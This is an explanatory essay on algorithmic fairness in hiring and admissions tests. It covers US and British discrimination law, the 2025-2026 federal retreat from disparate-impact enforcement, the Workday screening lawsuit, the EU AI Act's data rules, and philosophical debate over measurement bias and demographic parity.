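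Direct discrimination does not require hostility towards a group. Los Angeles once made its female employees pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund, because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that this violated Title VII, although the generalisation was true. In Britain, a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 therefore had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords ruled in 1990 that this was direct discrimination, whatever the council's motive.

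Case 2 of the training programme is direct discrimination in law if the programme refused the 200 people because they belonged to group B. The technical term is broader. Suppose the programme instead requires everyone who passed to attend an interview on a Saturday, and one in five of B's members can't come because of their religion. The groups had equal pass rates, and the rule has again produced a 10-point gap in admissions. By the formal definition, this is as directly discriminatory as Case 2. In British law it would normally be indirect discrimination, because the same requirement applies to everyone, and the programme could try to justify it. Direct discrimination generally can't be justified, except when it concerns age.

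A rule that corrects a biased record also counts as direct discrimination in the formal sense, even if it only gives everyone's school grades more weight. In law, a rule usually counts as direct discrimination only if it treats people differently because of their group.

Direct discrimination in the legal sense can also happen during measurement. An examiner who marks down group B's papers out of prejudice commits it, but in the technical sense the result is structural bias in the scores the programme receives.

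Indirect discrimination covers many cases of structural bias, but a claimant doesn't have to prove that the measurement is at fault. The Home Office, a British government department, required staff to pass a skills assessment before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the claimants didn't have to explain the disparity, but the employer had to justify the test as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Cases 1 and 3 would therefore start the same way in a British court, and any difference between them would emerge when the programme tried to justify its test.

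### The diploma requirement at Duke Power

American disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, notes that the company also introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts nevertheless found no intentional discrimination.

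Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better-paid jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined the company before the diploma requirement did those jobs satisfactorily without a diploma. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the diploma and test requirements, which excluded far more Black workers and had no demonstrated connection with doing the job well. It held that the employer's good intentions did not make them lawful.

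The problem was in the measurement. The diploma correctly recorded a gap in schooling that segregated schools had helped to create, but using it to measure ability at work made Black workers look much less capable than they were. Chief Justice Burger wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

### Validation and what it can miss

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

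1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The usual guide to the second step has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the Guidelines, using a test that has an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. The employer can do this by showing that

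- scores predict performance at work (criterion-related validity),
- the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist (content validity), or
- the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job (construct validity).

Validation makes courts examine the link between construct and record, but a test can be valid overall and still biased. The entrance test in case 1 is biased against group B, but across all 4,000 applicants, passing it correlates with being qualified at about 0.70, compared with 0.80 in case 3. A study that didn't separate the groups would probably validate both tests.

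The Guidelines partly deal with this. They describe a test as potentially unfair if one group typically scores lower and the difference isn't reflected in job performance, and they ask employers to investigate this where they have enough data. They also warn that supervisors' ratings, a common measure of performance, may be biased, a problem that machine learning developers much later came to call label bias.

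The table gives a rough idea of how the three cases might fare if an American employer ran the training programme.

| | Disparate treatment? | Could the employer justify the gap? | Could applicants point to a better practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | No, unless the employer chose the test to exclude B | Probably, because the test predicts who is qualified | Yes, if an equally effective test is fairer to B |
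| Case 2: unequal rule | Yes, if it refused the 200 because of their group | No, because business necessity doesn't excuse disparate treatment | They wouldn't need to |
| Case 3: real difference | No | Probably | A more accurate test wouldn't help, since a perfect one would widen the gap |

The third step may therefore matter most to people whom a faulty test underrates. It is also demanding, because they have to find a better test and show that it works.

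### The four-fifths rule

Under the Guidelines, enforcement agencies compare groups' selection rates to decide which procedures deserve scrutiny. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

In all three cases, the programme admits 40% of B and 50% of A, a ratio of exactly 0.8. This just satisfies the rule, and admitting one fewer person from B would break it. The rule doesn't use test scores or qualifications, so the result is the same whether the gap comes from a faulty test, an unequal decision rule or a real difference.

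Agencies can also act on a difference smaller than the ratio standard requires if it is statistically and practically significant. With 2,000 applicants in each group, a 10-point gap is more than six times its standard error, far beyond what chance would normally produce. An investigator would have reason to look further in every case, but would still not know what caused the gap.

Equal final results don't excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this final result disproved discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and those excluded by the test gain nothing when the employer promotes other members of their group. A training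 programme that achieved parity by admitting people at random would have the same problem, since it would still exclude most of the qualified people who had failed the test.

### Repairing a test without adjusting scores by group

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who knows that a test underrates group B by 10 points therefore may not add 10 points to the scores of that group's members.

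The ban applies whether the employer adds the points when scoring the test or when choosing among applicants. It has no exception for corrections that make the scores more accurate.

Congress was reacting to a practice called race norming. In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked applicants on an aptitude test only against others in the same broad racial group and sent employers the rankings. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences supported continuing some adjustment in 1989. It reasoned that an imperfect test wrongly rejects a larger share of the capable people in a lower-scoring group. Borsboom and colleagues later proved that even an unbiased ability test can do this. Opponents objected that people with the same answers got different results because of their race, and Congress agreed.

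Employers can still replace a test, remove a faulty question for everyone or change how much the test counts for all applicants. It is less clear how the ban applies to machine learning methods that use each group's error rates during training but don't adjust anyone's score afterwards.

Whether an employer may act to avoid a disparate impact can also depend on when it acts. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. The pass rate was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black candidates, a ratio of about 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and discarded the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit. The Court left employers free to consider, before giving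 a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. Its 2026 opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that reading, an employer who replaced a test would be safer with evidence that the new one measured ability better, because otherwise narrowing the racial gap could look like the purpose.

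### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to limit their use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

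The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, at the EEOC's request. It concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. Under its own reading of Title VII, unequal results would matter only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Each step of a claim would become harder for workers:

- They would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, with no help from the employer's own analysis.
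- Tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary.
- An alternative would have to be equally effective, and a reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness would defeat the claim.

The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. In June it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend an affirmative action programme by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains. On 28 October, it voted 2–1 to rescind 2012 guidance that cautioned employers about using arrest and conviction records. That guidance mattered for structural bias because an arrest may reflect where police patrol as well as what someone did. The EEOC added that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the 2012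 guidance.

The Uniform Guidelines were close to repeal by late 2026. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed their rescission among ten changes the EEOC planned for the coming year. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. OPM, the government's personnel office, had already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July, but kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

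None of this repeals the disparate-impact provisions that Congress enacted. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't bind federal courts and that workers can still sue. State and local agencies can also enforce their own laws. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that defendants will use the opinion's arguments in court, so judges may narrow the law.

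### Would less enforcement hide structural bias?

Supporters of the change argue that disparate-impact law encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that nearly every job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so employers who want to avoid lawsuits have an incentive to hire by group quotas. The Office also considers validation far too burdensome. By its count, the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

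Case 3 supports this argument. The test is equally accurate for both groups, but the employer may still have to pay for a study and defend it in court. Filling 200 more places from group B would be cheaper, but few of the people added would be qualified.

Critics reply that the law already allows for this. The National Women's Law Center (2026) stresses in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* that a gap alone doesn't make an employer liable, because the employer can defend a practice that predicts good performance. A group of former EEOC leaders, whose statement Husch Blackwell summarises, say the opinion offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few safeguards against untested AI hiring tools.

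The critics have the stronger case on structural bias. A test can underrate a group without anyone intending it, as in case 1, so a law aimed only at likely intent would miss most such tests. If courts presumed that tests were job-related, employers would also have less reason to run the studies that can distinguish case 1 from case 3. The existing system can still miss a biased test, though, because a study that pools the groups can validate it.

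Collecting data on group membership is also disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study its results by race, which makes them think about race in nearly every decision. But comparing a test's accuracy between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity each year. The commission argues that the reports are costly and unnecessary for enforcement (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports count workers in ten broad job categories. They don't include applicants' test scores or later performance, so they can't show whether a test is biased, but they can help investigators decide which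 employers to examine.

### A lawsuit over screening software

Private lawsuits may now be the main way to test American hiring software for disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

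In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. It accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

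The age claim rests on a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion. The case could also produce better evidence than rejected applicants normally have. Applicants see only decisions, but a court can order a company to disclose how its software scores people and what data it was trained on.

### The EU's rules on data

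The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, instead regulates the data before anyone has to prove discrimination. It classes AI systems for recruitment, university admissions and credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent or reduce them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who used the cost of care to represent medical need would have to state that assumption, and an auditor could then challenge it.

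The Act also permits developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. Access to sensitive data makes it easier to compare groups, but it doesn't supply a trustworthy measure of the construct. A developer could therefore follow the procedure and still miss a bias that affects every available record.

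As passed, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that developers need weren't ready. For uses such as recruitment, the requirements would then apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest.

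## Is the line between measurement and decision sound?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to state what they assume their data measure, so it treats the choice of measure as something they can answer for. But if someone chose a biased measure, it isn't obvious why that should count as a fault in measurement rather than in decision. It is also unclear whether constructs such as merit exist apart from the tests for them, whether anyone can check claims about them, and whether "we're all equal" (WAE) is a statement of fact or a moral demand.

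### Choosing a proxy is a decision

In the traditional account of measurement, a researcher who wants to study proficiency in mathematics first designs a test for it and then collects scores. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they tend instead to start with the data they already have and look for an outcome that could stand for the construct. They consider how well the outcome represents the construct, but also whether it is simple, whether a model can predict it, whether it carries over to other settings and whether they have the resources to use it. If an outcome fails on any of these, they may swap it for another or combine several.

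When a team predicts the cost of care instead of medical need because cost is easier to predict, it makes a decision. If cost understates one group's needs, that decision disadvantages the group. One could therefore blame the decision-maker for the label bias.

The best reply is that the line separates two kinds of error. Structural bias occurs when people from different groups have the same level of the construct but get different records. Direct discrimination occurs when people from different groups have the same record but are treated differently. Neither depends on who chose the record, so the same person can be responsible for both.

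Suppose the director of the training programme in case 1 chose the faulty test because it was cheaper than one that worked equally well for both groups. The director is to blame if the fault was known or easy to discover, but the remedy is still to replace the test.

This reply requires specifying what counts as the record, which can differ between organisations. A hospital that buys risk scores from a company treats the scores as its record. For the company, the record is the medical bills, and the scores are the output of its own rule. If the company's model gives one group lower scores than another group with the same bills, the company discriminates directly, and the hospital receives a structurally biased record.

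An error can also show up at a later stage than the one where it arose. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law*, use "technical bias" for inequalities that arise between the records and a model's predictions. One example they include is a model that diagnoses a disease well in women but poorly in men, because the health indicators it uses reveal less about the disease in men. The error shows up in the predictions but comes from records that represent men less well, so it is structural bias in the sense used here. Retraining the model on the same indicators can't supply the missing information.

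The line between measurement and decision is therefore sound for identifying what needs repair, as long as one specifies the construct and the record, but it is a poor guide to who is at fault.

### When people disagree about the construct

A record can distort a quality only if that quality exists apart from the record. People have a height before anyone measures it, although Jacobs and Wallach point out that measuring it still involves choices, such as whether to include shoes and whether a wheelchair user's sitting height matters more than their standing height. It is much less clear what a test of merit should match.

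Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that many American school districts use to infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Someone who thinks that good teachers make children curious will say that the model measures the wrong thing, while someone else may think that effectiveness means raising scores. They disagree about what effectiveness is, so more test scores won't settle the question.

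A measure can also help create what it measures. If lenders charge people with low credit scores more interest, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. The scores will then look accurate, even if those borrowers would have repaid a cheaper loan.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian have a modest reply to doubts about whether constructs are real. The 2021 version of their framework describes constructs as the best current understanding of what matters for a task, not as timeless ideals. People can revise them, and different purposes call for different ones. In 2016, for example, the three researchers suggested that a college might select by current ability, by innate potential, or by the ability applicants would have had if they had all come from the same social class.

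By a standard like that, the test in case 3 understates B if more of B's applicants would have learned the necessary mathematics at A's schools. What applicants would have learned is harder to check than what they can do now. Dunkelau and Duong say that the construct behind a student's record contains the grades the student should have received without discrimination. Another teacher can re-mark an essay that a prejudiced teacher marked too low, but if discrimination sent the student to a worse school, nobody can mark the essay the student would have written after a better education. Estimating that grade requires judging how a different life would have gone and which differences between lives should count.

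Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, recommend defining a contested concept explicitly before measuring it. For fairness, this means saying which benefits or harms are at stake and which differences between people can justify unequal treatment. In case 3, the programme would have to say whether an applicant's lack of schooling is a good reason to refuse them. An explicit definition shows people what they disagree about, though Truong and colleagues don't claim that it resolves moral disagreements. Jacobs and Wallach similarly want people to argue openly about what fairness means, as a dispute about values, because putting the dispute in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

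Disagreement about constructs makes claims of structural bias conditional on a stated purpose, but not meaningless. Defining merit as whatever the test measures would avoid the disagreement, but then no test could be biased. If the Duke Power Company had defined merit as having a diploma, its diploma requirement would have measured merit perfectly. The Supreme Court instead asked whether the diploma was related to job performance, which people can investigate.

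### Can anyone test claims about an unobservable construct?

Poe and El Mestari object that structural bias, as Friedler and colleagues define it, is a difference between the records and an unknowable construct. Anyone who concludes that measurement treats groups differently has to assume that the construct exists and that the records misrepresent it. Poe and El Mestari also doubt that decision-makers always need a construct. A lender may care about loan defaults and not about creditworthiness in the abstract.

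They suspect that researchers are too quick to treat gaps between groups as errors. If the groups really differ, an accurate model will show a difference, and calling it biased confuses how the world is with how it ought to be. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes from the lower pass rate in case 3 that the test must be faulty, because that person has assumed WAE without finding any evidence of bias.

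But people can test many claims about constructs. For example, researchers have compared pulse oximeter readings with blood tests, and the cost of care with patients' chronic illnesses. Where no better measure exists, they can still check the various types of validity. These checks don't give certainty, but validity is a matter of degree, as Chehbouni and colleagues note. Poe and El Mestari accept similarly uncertain evidence about samples. They say that good sampling never proves a sample is representative, yet data scientists can still estimate how much groups differ. By the same reasoning, researchers can estimate how much a record misrepresents a group.

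A representative sample can still contain inaccurate records. A list of every arrest in a country would represent arrests perfectly, but it might be a poor guide to who commits crimes. Even records of loan defaults may depend on who keeps them. In an example from Reuben Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, bank clerks are more lenient about repayment deadlines for men than for women. A lender that cares only about recorded defaults would then rely on the clerks' favouritism.

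Poe and El Mestari also ran an experiment on artificial data. One method for making two groups' data more alike reduced their measure of group difference from about 2,356 to 2.3 when applied at full strength. They present this as an illustration of how fairness methods can make a model reflect a different reality. However, they assume the original data were representative. If a faulty test had created the difference between two equal groups, the same method could have brought the data closer to the truth.

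Their objection is strongest when trustworthy outside evidence is unavailable, for instance when every question on a test is equally biased against one group. The claim that the test is structurally biased and the claim that it is accurate then both remain hypotheses. "What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) is also an assumption about the unobservable construct, so doubts about whether anyone can know the construct don't justify trusting the record by default.

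The two sides are closer on the remedy than they seem. Poe and El Mestari say the way to deal with skew between constructs and records is to choose observations that better represent the constructs, which is also the safest repair for structural bias.

### Two meanings of "we're all equal"

Friedler and colleagues allow the "We're All Equal" (WAE) axiom to mean either that the groups are equal or that the decision-maker should treat them as if they were. They use one axiom for both because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues separate the claim that groups have equal abilities now from the claim that they had equal potential at birth. Groups can have had equal potential at birth even if their abilities now differ, and that equal potential can then support a moral argument for treating them as equal.

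The two readings call for different remedies. On the factual reading, B's lower pass rate must come from the test, so the programme should look for a better test. That works in case 1, but it can't close the gap in case 3, because B has fewer qualified applicants. On the moral reading, the programme would expect most of the extra people it admits to be unqualified, so it would have a reason to teach them the missing mathematics first. A trusted retest can disprove only the factual reading.

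In a related argument, Binns attributes the supposed conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups to a disagreement over what caused the gap between groups. Each kind of fairness can be defined to fit either view of the cause.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Fairness to individuals | Fairness to groups |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare people by their unadjusted records | Require scores to be equally well calibrated in each group |
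| Unjust social structures | Adjust records by group before comparing people | Require demographic parity |

If a college adds points to one group's SAT scores, a rejected applicant with a higher original score might call this unfair. Binns thinks the applicant is really disputing the college's assumption that the groups faced unequal obstacles.

The category of "unjust social structures" still combines two problems that need different solutions. Besides the lenient clerks, Binns suggests that women may default more often because they are more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. In the case of the clerks, the bank has underestimated women who can repay, and correcting the records would help both them and the bank. In the case of the single parents, the records may be accurate, and adjusting them wouldn't make the loans easier to repay, though smaller or more flexible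 repayments might.

### Does injustice justify demographic parity?

Hertweck and colleagues consider a moral argument for correcting for measurement errors and unequal starting circumstances in the same way. People aren't responsible for errors in their records, so they shouldn't suffer for them. They aren't responsible for the circumstances they were born into either, so perhaps they shouldn't suffer for those. If groups start with equal potential, demographic parity would remove the effects of both.

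This argument goes too far if some of the differences that arise during people's lives are just. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities that result from luck, can accept those that result from people's own choices. Other philosophers think that parents do nothing unjust when they read to their children at bedtime, even if this gives the children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. Hertweck and colleagues therefore narrow the rule to require parity if and only if groups have equal potential and the gap comes from measurement error or injustice, though they then give two counterexamples to this narrower rule.

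In one example, discrimination has forced many members of a group to live near factories whose pollution makes a severe disorder more common in their unborn children. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes recurring migraines. Suppose doctors can predict perfectly which children will have the disorder. Their decisions will violate parity, because more children in the disadvantaged group need treatment. The gap is unjust, but enforcing parity would only add to the harm, since doctors would have to withhold treatment from a child who needs it or give it to one who doesn't.

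The other example concerns rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in the suburbs. Sending the drones where they will save the most people makes city residents ten times as likely to survive. Even if no injustice caused this housing pattern, Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances of rescue. They admit that this example is less decisive, and that a good policy would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

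Weerts and colleagues conclude that one must also consider how a decision affects the person who receives it. Every applicant in their hiring example benefits from an interview, but a loan can harm someone who can't repay it. If past injustice has made one group less able to repay, equal approval rates could leave more of its members with debts they can't afford. An argument for equal interview rates may therefore fail for loans, even when the same injustice caused the gaps between groups in both cases.

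### Who must answer for historical bias?

Historical bias falls outside both structural bias and direct discrimination. Even if unjust schooling explains the whole difference in qualifications in case 3, the test is not structurally biased and the rule does not directly discriminate. Whether the programme must do anything about historical bias is a separate moral question.

On a formal view of equal opportunity, the programme has done its duty if it judged everyone by relevant criteria, even if those criteria correlate closely with group membership. This view has some appeal, since the programme didn't run the schools. But if every employer and college takes it, people can carry the same disadvantage from school to training to work without anyone having to correct it.

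Substantive views demand more. John Rawls held that people with similar talent and ambition should have similar prospects, whatever their social background. Luck egalitarians want institutions to prevent or make up for disadvantages people didn't choose. These are mainly theories about how a whole society should arrange its institutions, so they don't settle how much a single employer or college must do. Weerts and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, a decision shouldn't worsen a person's position in society. They also doubt that it does much for equality to correct for unequal schooling only when someone applies for a job.

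The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises the same question about data, namely whether developers must only make sure that their data are accurate and representative or must also avoid perpetuating unfairness with accurate data. It describes an intermediate position held by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They argue that using such a model reinforces existing injustice. Their position gives developers a duty to improve accuracy, but that duty wouldn't help group B in case 3, where the test is already as accurate for B as for A.

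In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues for looking beyond isolated decisions to the inequalities around them. Binns also asks how people might change unjust structures instead of adjusting a model to hide their effects, and questions whether the organisation making the decisions should have that power.

It seems reasonable to expect more of decision-makers who helped cause the difference. A state that ran segregated schools has a stronger duty to their former students when they apply to its universities than a new private college does. It also matters whether the decision-maker can offer something that would help. A training programme is unusually well placed to teach the mathematics that applicants lack, while a lender can't make up for years of low wages by approving a loan that the borrower can't repay.
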